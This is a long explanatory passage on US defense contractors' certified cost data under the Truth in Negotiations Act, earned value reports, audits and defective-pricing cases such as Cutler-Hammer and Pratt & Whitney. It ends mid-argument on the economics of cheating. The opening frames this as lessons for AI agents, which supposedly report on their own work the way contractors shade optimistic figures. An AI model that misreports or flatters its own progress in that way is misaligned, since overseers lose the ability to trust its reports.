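# Certified contractor self-reporting: the Truth in Negotiations Act, earned value management and lessons for AI agents' reports

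## The buyer's problem and the people who check contractors' numbers

A company that sells to the US government without facing a competitor must often disclose its costs before agreeing on a price, then report on cost and progress while it does the work. In defense purchasing, two sets of rules govern much of this self-reporting. The Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA), a 1962 law now officially called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute, requires contractors to disclose certain facts about cost and certify that those facts are accurate, complete and current. Earned value management, which compares the work a contractor has finished with the money it has spent, produces the reports made during the work.

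Federal agencies spent over $750 billion on procurement contracts in fiscal year 2024, about 60 percent of it by the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). Because so much public money depends on what contractors report, auditors have spent decades comparing the reports with the results.

Their findings are relevant to a newer problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and then report on what they did. The person who assigned the task is often in the position of a government buyer with one supplier, because the agent that did the work is also the main source of information about it.

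### Why the market gives no price

When two companies bid independently for the same contract, each has a reason to undercut the other, so the buyer can treat the winning bid as rough evidence of what the work is worth. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, treats this as the normal way to get a "fair and reasonable" price, and two competing offers are enough to count as adequate competition, according to Neenan (2023) in *Department of Defense Contract Pricing*. A sole-source purchase, in which the government considers only one supplier, is legally an exception that officials must justify in writing, for instance because only one company can meet the requirement or because the need is unusually urgent. The government may also be the only customer for a weapon, in which case it has no other buyer's price for comparison.

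Two officials of the Defense Department's Inspector General, Fine and Hull (2019), told a House committee in *DOD Inspector General Report on Excess Profits by TransDigm Group, Inc* that, without competition, the price of a part the department cannot do without becomes whatever the department will pay. A missing part can ground an aircraft even if the part is cheap to make, and a seller who knows this can base the price on the aircraft's usefulness instead of the part's cost.

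A contracting officer, the government official who negotiates, signs and administers a contract, has some substitutes for a market price, but they are weaker than they look. One is the price the government paid last time, which helps only if that price was sound. Fine and Hull cited a 2015 audit of parts from Meggitt Aircraft Braking Systems in which a contracting officer had relied on earlier, inflated prices. The auditors concluded that the government had not received a fair and reasonable price for 51 of 54 parts. Another substitute is a second bidder. In the Inspector General's sample of 47 spare parts from TransDigm, a maker of aircraft components, contracting officers had cited competition to justify the price of four. For three of those four, the rival bidders planned to buy the part from TransDigm and resell it.

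The buyer's remaining option is to ask the supplier what the work costs and add a reasonable profit, but the supplier may decline. Contracting officers asked TransDigm for cost data 16 times and received it once, on the only contract large enough for TINA to compel disclosure. TransDigm's profit on that part was 11 percent, and it was the only part in the sample with a profit below the auditors' benchmark of 15 percent. One contract is weak evidence, and larger orders may differ from small ones in other ways, but the result fits the law's reasoning that a buyer who can see the costs can use them to bargain.

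Requiring contractors to disclose their data may also reduce competition. Some commentators close to the defense industry complain that the government's accounting rules and audits are inflexible and discourage companies from taking defense work. Neenan lists looser data requirements as an option for Congress, on the theory that more companies would compete and prices would fall. If so, a strict disclosure rule could lead to more of the sole-source purchases it is meant to police, though the size of the effect remains unclear.

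### What each type of contract rewards

The reason to shade a number depends on who pays when the work costs more than planned, and the contract type settles that.

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the parties agree on a price and the contractor keeps or loses the difference between that price and the actual cost. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a $100 million contract for cybersecurity software. If the work costs $90 million, the contractor makes $10 million, and if it costs more than $100 million, the contractor takes a loss. So any cost that the contractor persuades the buyer to accept before signing, and later avoids, becomes profit. After signing, the price no longer depends on cost, so the buyer has less need of cost reports. But the buyer still bears the risk of late delivery or no delivery, and the contractor can have reasons to be slow with bad news, since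 forecasting a cost above the fixed price means admitting a loss. In 2024, Boeing reported growing losses of this kind to investors on its T-7A trainer and KC-46A tanker programs.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, by contrast, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and, in the common version, adds a fixed fee as profit. If the estimated cost is $10 million and the fee is $2 million, but the work costs $12 million, the government pays $14 million and the contractor still earns its $2 million. The FAR says such contracts give "only a minimum incentive to control costs". Padding the initial estimate gains the contractor little except an argument for a larger fee. The contractor may even have reason to estimate low, because a low estimate makes a program easier to approve and the contractor bears almost none of the later overrun. TINA does not help with low estimates, since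 its remedy is for prices that bad data pushed up. Once work starts, the contractor is paid for as long as the buyer continues the program, and an optimistic progress report helps persuade the buyer to continue.

The least predictable work tends to be done under cost-reimbursement contracts. *PGI 216.1*, the Defense Department's guidance on selecting contract types, names cost reimbursement as the preferred choice for development, particularly of major defense systems, and recommends fixed prices once risk is low enough to price the work realistically. So the buyer depends most on the contractor's progress reports during development, when the contractor itself knows least about how the work will turn out.

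Incentive contracts use a formula to divide savings and overruns between the agency and the contractor. In another of the Congressional Research Service's examples, an agency orders a space launch system at a target cost of $200 million, with a target fee of $16 million and a 50 percent contractor share of any saving or overrun. If the contractor finishes at $190 million, it keeps half of the $10 million saving, which raises its fee to $21 million. At $210 million, the fee falls to $11 million. Department of Defense guidance on these contracts cites a 2014 analysis that found them highly correlated with better cost and schedule performance. The correlation may partly reflect selection, since officials can set a credible target only for work they already understand fairly well.

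The formula also rewards a high target, because the contractor collects its share of a "saving" whether it comes from good management or an inflated target. A related type, the cost-plus-award-fee contract, replaces the formula with an official's judgement of the contractor's performance, on criteria that may include cost control and schedule. The contractor's reports help to shape that judgement and therefore affect its fee.

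### One contract at two moments

Suppose that only one company can build the launch system in the earlier example. Shortly before the parties agree on the target cost, the company's purchasing department receives a quotation from an engine supplier that is $10 million below the figure in the proposal. If the company discloses it, the target drops to $190 million, work that costs $190 million earns only the $16 million fee, and the government pays $206 million. If the company withholds it, the target remains $200 million, the same work earns $21 million, and the government pays $211 million, so withholding the quotation earns the company an extra $5 million at the government's expense.

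Two years later the engine has failed several tests, and the company's engineers privately expect a final cost of $230 million. At that cost the formula gives a fee of $1 million, leaving aside the minimum fee that such contracts usually set. This month's progress report won't change the fee, but it can change what the buyer does. A forecast of $230 million could lead to a review, a smaller order or a search for alternatives, while a forecast of $205 million would give the company more time, in which the tests might start to go well. The company therefore has reason to report a low number now, though it earlier had reason to report a high one.

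None of this requires anyone to lie. The engineer who made the low forecast may sincerely hope to meet it, and the manager who prefers it to a colleague's gloomier one may believe it too. The harm also differs. An auditor can work out how much the undisclosed quotation cost the government, and the government can reclaim that sum. Because of the optimistic forecast, the government lost the chance to change course while there was still money to save, which a refund can't restore.

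The two regimes cover these two moments. Before signature, the contractor submits certified cost or pricing data, meaning facts about cost that it certifies as accurate, complete and current as of the date the parties agree on the price. Congress recently narrowed this duty by raising the threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts entered into after June 30, 2026, as Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) explains. After signature, on large contracts where the buyer carries cost risk, the contractor sends earned value reports, which compare the budgeted cost of the work completed so far with its actual cost. Both regimes raise the questions of what the contractor must report, who can check it, and what happens when it is wrong.

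### Facts and judgements

The U.S. Code's *Chapter 271* defines cost or pricing data as all facts that, as of the date of agreement, a prudent buyer or seller "would reasonably expect to affect price negotiations significantly". The definition excludes information that is a matter of judgement but includes the facts behind the judgement.

In the launch example, the engine supplier's quotation is a fact. It has a date and an amount, and an auditor who finds it in the files can show that the company had it before the price was settled. The company's belief that the next engine will need three rounds of testing is a judgement, and the law does not require anyone to certify it. But if the last engine needed five rounds, the record of those rounds is a fact, and the company must disclose it even though it undermines the estimate. The buyer can then use that record to reach a different judgement.

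The law treats facts and estimates differently for a practical reason. A court can find that a quotation was fake after someone swore it was genuine, but an estimate of future cost can turn out to be wrong without anyone having misstated anything. A company penalized for every wrong forecast would either refuse to forecast or add a large safety margin.

Progress reports mix facts and judgements more thoroughly. The contractor's spending on wages this month is a fact, which an auditor can trace to the payroll. The estimate at completion, a forecast of the contract's total cost, is a judgement. The share of work complete falls between the two, because it may be based on a count of delivered parts or on a supervisor's opinion that a half-written piece of software is 60 percent done. A reader who sees both kinds of figure in the same column cannot tell them apart.

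### Who checks

The contracting officer is legally responsible for determining that a price is fair and reasonable, and records the reasoning in a price negotiation memorandum that auditors may later use. The program manager, who runs the program and answers for its cost, schedule and performance, is the main reader of progress reports. That role can conflict with checking the reports, because a manager with a budget to defend may be as reluctant as the contractor to see a bad forecast in writing.

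Two specialist agencies support contracting officers. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) examines contractors' cost data before and after award. The Defense Department set it up in 1965 under Secretary Robert McNamara to replace separate audit functions in the military services, and its director reports to the department's Comptroller, according to GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009). DCAA's role is advisory, and the contracting officer decides whether to act on what its auditors question. The agency's independence has at times been in doubt. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) administers contracts after signature and judges whether a contractor's earned value management system (its procedures and software for planning work and recording progress) complies with the official standard.

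Two other reviewers oversee them and take no part in the purchase. The department's Inspector General sets policy for all the department's audits, reviews DCAA's quality control every three years and runs its own audits. In the TransDigm case, the Inspector General's staff obtained the cost figures that contracting officers had asked for and mostly failed to get, but by then the department had bought the parts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, outside the department, and can examine the auditors as well as the contractors.

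Several of these bodies now use new names. An executive order of September 5, 2025 allowed the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, and the Inspector General signs its 2026 reports as the DoW Office of Inspector General. The department's legal name has not changed. In July 2026 the House voted 216 to 212 to change it in its version of the annual defense authorization bill, and a Senate committee approved similar language, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the final text in late November, according to newspaper columnist Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026).

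The agencies that check contractors' numbers are also being reorganized. DCAA has shut 40 small offices, has picked six more for closure and plans to consolidate into a headquarters and 23 hubs, according to Federal News Network's *DCAA to close additional offices amid agency reorganization* (2026). The agency describes this as a saving and will keep staff at key contractor sites, so the closures alone do not prove that it will audit less. In October 2025, DCMA replaced its three regional commands, which held 60 percent of its workforce. Contractors already certify less of what they tell the government because the TINA threshold has risen. In August 2026 the department also invited them to suggest ways to streamline data and audit requirements for their business systems, which include the accounting and earned value systems that produce the reports.

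## What contractors must certify before a price is agreed

Congress wrote TINA after auditors had spent several years reading contractors' files. In 1951, during the Korean War, it gave GAO (then the General Accounting Office) the right to inspect the books of companies with negotiated contracts, which were priced by bargaining instead of sealed bids. GAO began a large program of these audits in 1956, and from 1957 it sent Congress many reports on overpriced defense contracts. Two reports from May and July 1959 did much to bring about the law, according to Pettit's 1964 article *The Defective Pricing Law and Implementing Regulations*, which mostly takes the contractors' side.

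In a typical case, the contractor had firmer or more recent cost figures than the ones in its proposal, and the government's negotiators didn't know about them. Keller (1968), GAO's general counsel, said in *Role of the General Accounting Office in the Enactment and Implementation* that the audits did not show that most contractors had wilfully misled the government. Canizares, in *Cost or Pricing Data Requirements*, reports that GAO found $61 million in overcharges on military contracts between 1957 and 1962, of which the government recovered $48 million.

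The Defense Department first tried to solve the problem by regulation. From October 1959, contractors had to certify their cost data on noncompetitive contracts above $100,000, and from January 1961 a contract clause let the government cut the price if the data was faulty. The department then told Congress that a law was unnecessary. GAO disagreed because it had found that 121 of 364 prime contracts (those between the government and its main supplier) signed since the rule began lacked the required certified data. The Air Force had been diligent, but the Army and Navy had not applied the rule to about half of the relevant contracts GAO examined. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, argued that officials would follow the requirement if it became law.

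Vinson was originally concerned with incentive contracts. GAO had examined 218 of them, worth over $8.8 billion, and contractors had overrun the target cost in only two. Unbiased estimates should miss in both directions, so this record suggests padded targets, although contractors working hard to earn the incentive would also account for some of it. Several senators saw no reason to limit the bill to incentive contracts, and the final version covered all types of negotiated contracts, with exceptions such as competitive and commercial purchases. President Kennedy signed it on September 10, 1962.

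### Certificates with little behind them

Five years later, officials were collecting certificates but often little else. GAO's *Need for Compliance with the "Truth-in-Negotiations" Act of 1962* (1967) covers 237 military construction contracts and contract changes, each worth more than $100,000. Contracting officers had exempted 50 of them, nearly always citing price competition. The law clearly applied to the other 187, and in 155 of those the contractor had supplied no data or too little to analyze its costs.

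Contractors had signed the certificate in most cases, but at the Army's Cape Canaveral office they had supported less than 2 percent of $13 million in contract changes with information an auditor could trace to a source. At Norton Air Force Base in California, contractors proposed $46 million for 46 changes and settled for $39 million, often for work different from what they had priced. Nobody asked them to revise the data, so some of the certificates covered costs for work the government wasn't buying.

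Officials at these agencies believed that comparing each proposal with an estimate by the government's own engineers was a better check. GAO found that when a proposal came in above the government's estimate, the engineers often raised their estimate based on what they learned in the negotiation. At the New York office they had done so substantially in two of the three changes that GAO reviewed. An estimate revised in this way is not much of a check on the contractor's price. The Army's and Navy's internal auditors had reported none of these lapses. Compliance was probably worse at the construction agencies than elsewhere, since many of their staff doubted that the law applied to construction at all, but GAO had told Congress in January 1967 that compliance on supply and development contracts also needed to improve.

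The missing data mattered because the government can show that a certified figure was wrong only if it knows which figure the contractor certified. Keller thought a certificate "of very little use" without that knowledge. Some contractors had argued that they met their duty by letting auditors into the files, and the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, the tribunal for defense contract disputes, had come close to agreeing in one decision. Keller asked whether a company could hand over 20 file cabinets, or two carloads of records, and call that a submission. New rules in November 1967 disallowed this and required the contractor to submit its data or identify them in writing.

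### From proposal to signature

The procedure that grew out of these disputes starts before the parties bargain. Under *10 U.S.C. § 3702*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the duty to certify currently applies to a defense contract when the agency expects only one bid and a price above the threshold. Large changes to an existing contract can also trigger the duty.

The company then submits a proposal that breaks its price into elements such as labor, materials, overhead and profit, and it must show where the numbers came from. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), which replaced the department's rules on negotiated contracts in March 2026, includes a checklist that illustrates what officials now expect. The checklist applies to proposals for the labor and overhead rates that a company uses to price its contracts.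 For each rate, the company must give the basis of the estimate and explain how it got from known data to any figure based on judgement. If it doesn't attach a supporting document, it must say where the document is and name the person who holds it. It must also disclose changes it expects to affect the rates, such as a reorganization or the closure of a plant.

Bargaining can take months, and the company's costs change in the meantime, so the duty to disclose continues until the parties agree on the price. The 1962 law let them choose a cut-off date for the data, as close to the agreement as practicable. The department's 1967 rules let negotiators set different dates for different kinds of data. Keller gave the example of a company's overhead rate, which may be less current than a price it has just received from a subcontractor. But significant data generally had to be current on the day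 of the agreement.

Before the government awards the contract, someone at the company signs the certificate, vouching for the data only to the best of their knowledge and belief. Knowingly certifying false data is a crime. An honest mistake isn't criminal, though the company may still owe the government a refund.

Subcontractors sometimes do most of the work, so the prime contractor's own data may cover less than half of the price. The law therefore applies to subcontractors at every level. A supplier must certify its data if its subcontract is above the threshold and every company above it in the chain also had to certify. A prime contractor usually settles its price with the government before it signs its subcontracts, so since January 1970 the department has required it to collect data from its prospective subcontractors and submit that data with its own, according to a later GAO review.

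Contractors disliked this part of the law from the start. Pettit pointed out that a supplier might have to show its costs to a prime contractor that was also its competitor. The legal department of the Hercules Powder Company counted more than 50 combinations of prime contract and subcontract, each requiring its own selection from 22 clauses. Subcontracting also creates more opportunities for outdated data to go unnoticed. According to GAO's *Contract Pricing* (1988), a Navy contract for cruise missile test equipment was overpriced by $1,239,361 because a subcontractor hadn't given the prime contractor its latest material prices, and the prime contractor hadn't used the latest prices in its own files for five power management centers.

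### Which facts count

The regulation in force in 1967, which GAO quoted, required contractors to disclose facts including supplier quotations, one-time costs, changes in production methods or volume, trends in labor efficiency, and decisions about whether to make or buy parts. Its practical test for such data was whether they could be verified.

Suppose a company building a launch vehicle estimates that assembly will take 400,000 hours of labor. That estimate is a judgement, and the company doesn't certify it. If the last two vehicles took 600,000 and 500,000 hours, those totals are facts, and the company must disclose them. The buyer may well accept that the next vehicle will continue the trend. But if the company knows that the second vehicle took fewer hours only because a subcontractor did some of the assembly, it must disclose that fact too, because the buyer would otherwise misread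 the trend.

A management decision about the future can be a fact. If the directors have decided to move assembly to a cheaper plant next year, that decision is a fact because it has a date and a record. The company has to disclose it even though the saving is still a guess. In Keller's account, a production method that someone has only proposed, and that is at best remotely feasible, does not count as a fact.

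The harder cases concern options that the company doesn't expect to use. Keller imagined a contractor with two quotations for the same part that plans to accept the higher one, perhaps because it trusts that supplier more. He did not blame the contractor for basing its estimate on the higher quotation, but he thought it should probably disclose both, because it might change its mind. In the Sparton case of 1967, a contractor had ended up buying from a supplier whose quotation it had left out. The appeals board held that a contractor didn't have to list every quotation from suppliers whose reliability it had not yet evaluated, at least for a critical part.

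Government and industry were arguing over the definition in the same year. In May 1967 the department proposed to cover all existing facts that "might" affect the negotiation. Industry objected that this would make liability almost unlimited, and asked for a duty that covered only the data a contractor had used, or should have used in normal practice, to build its price. The department's version would have exposed contractors to claims over any fact that looked relevant in hindsight, while under industry's version what the buyer could see would have depended on the contractor's own plan. The surviving wording, which covers what prudent buyers and sellers would expect to matter, was a compromise and leaves some room for dispute.

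### What a large company has to know about itself

"Accurate", "complete" and "current" are separate requirements. Suppose a company submits a supplier's quotation. The data are accurate if the amount matches the supplier's letter, complete if they also include a cheaper quotation from another supplier, and current if they include the revised quotation that arrived last week. The data can be incomplete or out of date even if every number in them is accurate.

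A small workshop can do this by checking one filing cabinet. In a large company, buyers in the purchasing department receive the quotations, the factory records labor hours, accountants calculate overhead, and executives decide which plants to close. The people who negotiate with the government may work in none of these places, but the person who signs the certificate relies on information from all of them. The company therefore has to ask its departments what has changed shortly before it agrees on a price.

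A company can fall short by negotiating with outdated figures, as American Bosch Arma did. Lanoue (1968), in *The "Truth-in-Negotiating" Clause of P.L. 87-653*, describes its case as the first to reach the appeals board under the regulation that preceded TINA. The company submitted its proposal for missile guidance sets on May 31, 1960. Air Force auditors reviewed it in June and did not object to the figures for purchased parts. Over the summer, lower prices became available for some of the parts, but in September the company negotiated with the figures from May. The board found that the data were out of date and ordered a price reduction. The contracting officer had put the effect on the price at $45,529, on a contract worth about $15 million.

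The board also accepted that a quotation took two weeks to a month to get from the company's mail into its records, so it treated August 15 as the last day on which data were reasonably available for the September talks. This is fair to a company that can't know everything at once, but it also means that slow paperwork reduces what a company has to disclose. A contractor that expects its prices to fall therefore has little reason to speed up the paperwork.

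Later audits found much larger gaps. GAO (1988) told Congress about a contractor that had failed to disclose relevant pricing data on 84 of 144 material items, which raised the price of two contracts by $8.4 million. GAO blamed the wider overpricing in its audits, about $18 million, on both inadequate estimating systems and breaches of the law. A contractor that fails to disclose data on more than half of its items may be hiding its prices or may have no working method of collecting them, and the government overpays by the same amount either way.

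### How $100,000 became $10 million

The threshold in the 1962 law was $100,000, the same as in the 1959 regulation. According to Canizares, a 1994 law raised it to $500,000, and by 2018 it stood at $750,000. Congress then set it at $2 million for contracts entered into after June 30, 2018. Section 1804 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 raised it to $10 million, effective July 2026.

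Law firms give two figures for the threshold that the $10 million replaced, and both are correct. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Provisions for Government Contractors in the 2026 NDAA* (2025) gives $2 million, which is still the statutory amount for older contracts, as the text in PolicyRisk's *Required cost or pricing data and certification* shows. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* gives $2.5 million, the amount that officials apply to those contracts. The regulation that contracting officers follow adjusts the statutory amount for inflation, and the adjusted amount reached $2.5 million in October 2025, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Increases the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act (TINA) Threshold*.

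The old, lower threshold will stay in use for years. A change to an older contract generally follows the threshold in that contract, so a $4 million change to a contract from 2025 can still require a certificate while a new $9 million contract does not. A subcontract signed today may also fall under the lower threshold if the prime contract is older. When the new threshold took effect, the published regulation still showed $2.5 million, and Inside Government Contracts advised companies that they might have to remind contracting officers of the change.

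Lawyers also disagree on whether the new figure applies outside defense. Crowell & Moring describes it as a rule for defense contracts, whereas JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* describes it as covering both civilian and military contracts. Inside Government Contracts cites a provision that amends Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, while civilian agencies have their own version of TINA in Title 41. This suggests that the figure applies only to defense contracts, but another part of the act could have changed the civilian law.

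### The argument over the threshold

Supporters of a higher threshold mostly point to the cost of compliance. When Congress raised it in 2018, the House Armed Services Committee wanted to cut paperwork, speed up smaller contracts and bring the threshold closer to the one for audits. In January 2019 the Section 809 Panel, an advisory group Congress had set up to streamline defense buying, went further. It complained that contracting officers often relied only on cost data and passed over other ways of judging a price, which kept out companies that lacked the accounting systems to produce such data or considered them confidential. Pettit had argued in 1964 that contractors can pass most of the administrative cost on to the government, in which case the government pays for the data whether or not they lower the price.

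A high threshold can also exempt many contracts while keeping most of the money under the rule. The same 2026 act raised the threshold for the related Cost Accounting Standards from $2 million to $35 million. Miller & Chevalier cites an official estimate that this would exempt about half of the companies covered but keep the standards in force for over 90 percent of the dollars. If purchases under TINA are similarly concentrated, the government loses little by exempting the smaller ones.

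The Defense Department's Inspector General, Glenn Fine, took the opposite view after the TransDigm audit. He called the aim of the 2018 increase laudable but told a House committee that it left contracting officers with less information, especially about parts with a single supplier. Officers can still ask for uncertified data below the threshold. Under the federal rules, a company that refuses a required request is ineligible for the contract unless the head of the agency decides that the award is in the government's interest, but agencies will usually make that exception when they need a part from its only maker. The department reviewed its rules after the audit and found "no panacea to force uncooperative contractors" to hand over such data without new legislation, as quoted by Canizares. Ellen Lord, then the department's head of acquisition, was less concerned and wrote in December 2019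 that contracting officers had prevented most attempts to overcharge.

Inflation explains only part of the increase. US consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1962, so the 1962 threshold would now be a little over $1 million if adjusted for inflation. The 2026 threshold is about nine times that.

The supporters' case is also weaker for sole-source purchases. TINA already exempts contracts where companies compete on price, and most purchases of commercial products, whatever their size. So for most of the contracts between $2.5 million and $10 million that no longer need a certificate, the buyer has neither a rival bid nor a commercial price for comparison. The panel's advice to use market information instead of cost data works best for goods that have a market. For a $9 million order from the only company that makes the part, the contracting officer now has to judge the price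 using whatever information the company chooses to provide.

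## How overcharges from bad data are found and repaid

On contracts that still need a certificate, the government can reclaim an overcharge caused by inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data. Officials call this defective pricing. DCAA's auditors look for it by comparing the data the contractor disclosed with the data in its files when the parties agreed on the price. If the contracting officer acts on their findings, the contractor can appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

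### What the government has to prove

Suppose a contractor proposes $6.0 million for materials. Before the parties agree on a price, its purchasing department receives new quotations that bring the total down to $5.2 million, and its negotiators never mention them. According to a guide for contractors in the National Law Review, the government has to show that each of these statements is more likely true than not:

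1. The quotations count as cost or pricing data.
2. They were reasonably available to the contractor by the date of the agreement.
3. The contractor did not disclose them to the contracting officer or the officer's representatives.
4. The government relied on the old figure of $6.0 million.
5. That reliance raised the price.

The contractor is liable even if its negotiators hadn't heard about the quotations, and slow paperwork is generally no excuse. Officials have sometimes been more lenient. GAO (1993) reviewed how the Defense Department settled these claims and described a $605 million purchase of combat vehicles in which auditors had identified over $37 million of defective pricing. The contracting officer accepted that the company could not have passed on raw material prices it received eight days before it signed the certificate. The officer also chose a different baseline for the calculation,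 and the government recovered a little over $5 million four years after the first audit report.

The law does not cover prices that the contractor obtains after the agreement. In its 1988 testimony, GAO said the department could not recover an estimated $5.4 million from one contractor because the lower quotations had arrived after negotiations ended. The same contractor had failed to disclose data on more than half of its material items, so it had overcharged on some items and saved legitimately on others.

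Reliance and a higher price would be hard to prove directly, because nobody can observe the deal the parties would have made with honest data. Courts therefore presume that the government's negotiators relied on the data and that each hidden dollar raised the price by a dollar. Contractors have rebutted these presumptions by showing that a supplier had withdrawn its quotation, that cheaper supplies had run out, or that nobody in the government had looked at the data.

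A contractor can't defend itself by arguing that it would have got the same price anyway because it was the only supplier or had the stronger bargaining position. It can't argue that the contracting officer should have noticed the defect, unless it did something to point the defect out. It also can't argue that the parties agreed only on a total price, or that it never signed the certificate.

The ban on the sole-source argument matters most, because a company with no competitors could nearly always claim that it would have refused to sell for less. As *Wynne, Secretary of the Air Force v. United Technologies Corp* (2006) recounts, the Federal Circuit accepted a version of this claim in its 1986 Universal Restoration decision. The contractor had shown that it would have accepted no lower price, so the court concluded that accurate data would have led to no contract at all and that the bad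 data had not raised the price. If any sole supplier could use that reasoning, the government would lose its refund on the purchases where it most needs one.

### Working out the refund

The hidden quotations were $0.8 million lower than the proposal. If the contract adds 5 percent for overhead, the overcharge grows to $0.84 million, and a 10 percent profit on top of that brings it to $0.924 million:

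$0.8 million × 1.05 × 1.10 = $0.924 million

The government is entitled to this sum plus interest, but the starting figure can be disputed. DCAA generally uses the contractor's last proposal before negotiations began, adjusted for any data the contractor submitted later. If the negotiators had already brought the materials price down to $5.8 million, the overcharge would be $0.6 million, or $0.693 million with overhead and profit. The contractor would have to show that the concession was for materials rather than another cost such as labor.

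The undisclosed price may also be a poor estimate of what the buyer would have paid. In one case, the cheaper supplies would have required extra labor by the contractor, and the appeals board split the difference between the two prices.

A contractor can reduce the refund if it also made mistakes in the government's favor, a deduction called an offset. If the same company had accidentally left $0.3 million of cable out of its materials, the net overstatement would be $0.5 million and the refund would fall to $0.5775 million. The understated figure has to be a fact rather than an estimate, and it has to come from the same contract. The contractor also loses the offset if it knew about the understatement when it certified the data. If the forgotten cable had cost $1.0 million, the refund would fall to zero, but the contractor couldn't collect the excess from the government.

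On an incentive contract, the government gets back less than the reduction in the target price, because the contractor kept only a share of the false saving. In one case, GAO found that the department reported that its officers had upheld $5.2 million, while the contract was reduced by $2.4 million.

### Cutler-Hammer's mistakes

The rule on offsets comes from a dispute over an electronic reconnaissance system that Cutler-Hammer built for the Air Force in the 1960s. The company assembled a team from several departments to write its proposal quickly. The team's chart gave the number of each subassembly in a whole system, but some members read it as the number in each replaceable unit and multiplied it again. This overstated the number of subassemblies by about 50 percent and the cost by $504,483. Other errors left out purchased parts worth slightly more than the overstated cost.

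The appeals board refused to count the omissions against the overcharge because it thought Congress meant the law only to recover overcharges. The U.S. Court of Claims reversed that part of the decision in *Cutler-Hammer, Inc. v. United States* (1969). It reasoned that Congress wanted contractors to earn incentive profit through efficient work instead of inflated estimates, and that if the errors cancel out, there is no unearned profit to recover.

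Judge Davis dissented on this point, though he admitted that the evidence of what Congress intended was thin. He noted that an industry group had asked senators for offsets in 1962 and had not got them. He also thought that contractors would take more care if their mistakes could only hurt them, and that offsets might encourage companies to "buy in", which means bidding below cost to win a contract and recovering the loss later. The modern rule against offsets for known understatements addresses much of the concern about buying in, but it doesn't make careless contractors more careful.

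The other half of the case concerned antennas. Cutler-Hammer had asked five companies for quotations, and only Aero-Geo-Astro had replied. It was the only company that had made the lens needed for this purpose, and it asked for $406,445. Three days before negotiations began in February 1964, a company called Transco offered to do the job for $91,260. Cutler-Hammer asked Transco for a technical proposal the next day, negotiated with the Air Force for a week without mentioning the offer, and later bought antennas from Transco.

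The court held that Cutler-Hammer should have disclosed Transco's quotation because Cutler-Hammer had gone beyond receiving it and was considering Transco as a supplier. The board had thought a price from an unproven company needed some allowance for risk, so the court left the parties to negotiate the refund. The refund was therefore likely to be smaller than the gap of about $315,000 between the quotations.

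Judge Nichols objected that the company would have been safe if it had thrown Transco's offer in the waste basket. The criticism is fair, because a contractor that must disclose only the quotations it takes an interest in has a reason not to investigate cheap ones. Janice Muskopf, a contracting officer who settled 50 defective pricing cases and recovered more than $50 million, reads the duty more broadly. She thinks a company must disclose a supplier's quotation even if it based its estimate on something else. Under that reading, a contractor gains nothing by ignoring a cheap offer, although it has more to collect and report.

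### What happens when nobody reads the data

The largest dispute over reliance arose from a competition. Pratt & Whitney was for years the only supplier of engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters, until the Air Force invited GE Aircraft to bid against it in the early 1980s. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. United Technologies Corp* (2015), Pratt misstated its bill of materials, its inflation forecasts and the discounts it expected from suppliers in its 1983 bid, hoping to discourage the Air Force from splitting the work between the two companies. The Air Force split it anyway and bought three quarters of the first year's engines from GE. In each later year it asked both companies to improve their offers, and Pratt cut its prices and won back most of the business.

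In 1998 the government claimed a price reduction of roughly $300 million under TINA from United Technologies, Pratt's owner. The appeals board agreed that some of the data were defective and at first found that the Air Force had relied on them, but it also found that the company's offsets were larger than the government's claims. On reconsideration, the board found that the Air Force had not relied on the data. No auditor, price analyst, contracting officer or member of the cost panel had reviewed the data in Pratt's final offer before the award. Two officials testified that they had relied on the data being accurate, but the board did not find this persuasive 17 years later.

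The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in 2006. The government had argued that it only needed to show that Pratt had used the bad data to calculate its price. The judges said the data must also have misled the buyer, and noted that Congress had considered removing this requirement in 1986. One proposal would have barred contractors from disputing reliance, but the law Congress passed lets a contractor defend itself by showing that the government didn't rely on the data.

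The rule that the government can recover an overcharge only if it relied on the bad data seems reasonable where competition set the price, because the government then paid a market price. It is harder to defend for a sole-source contract, where an official who skips the data has no rival bid to compare the price with. The rule can also protect a contractor whose data are obviously bad. GAO described a contract worth over $3 billion to manage a civilian health care program. Auditors had recommended cutting its price by more than $21 million, but the contracting officer rejected the cut because the government had known during negotiations that the data were inaccurate and therefore hadn't relied on them.

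The government can meet the reliance requirement indirectly. If a negotiator uses an audit or an engineer's estimate that drew on the contractor's data, the government has relied on those data even if the negotiator never saw them. In the Pratt case, though, the Air Force had audited the company's first proposal but couldn't connect that audit to the final offer it accepted.

The government had also sued under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits false claims. It won $7 million in penalties, but the courts could not settle how much the false figures had cost it. In 2008 the trial court put the damages at zero, partly because Pratt's later discounts had made up for the overstatements. After an appeal, the same court awarded $657 million, including tripled damages, restitution and interest. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit held that the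 evidence did not support this sum because the government's expert had ignored competition between the two companies, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. United Techs. Corp* (2015). Bartlit Beck, the law firm that led the company's defense at trial, says the case ended very favorably for its client.

The estimates differed so much because the expert assumed that every overstated dollar had raised the price by a dollar, and that the rest of the price would have moved in proportion. TINA's presumption in the government's favor is similar. The assumption is reasonable enough when a buyer accepts a proposal line by line, but Pratt and GE had been cutting their total prices for years.

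### When cheating pays

If an overcharged buyer can recover only the overcharge, a dishonest contractor has little to lose. Suppose a contractor overcharges by X dollars, has a chance p of being caught, and repays m times the overcharge if it is. Its expected gain is

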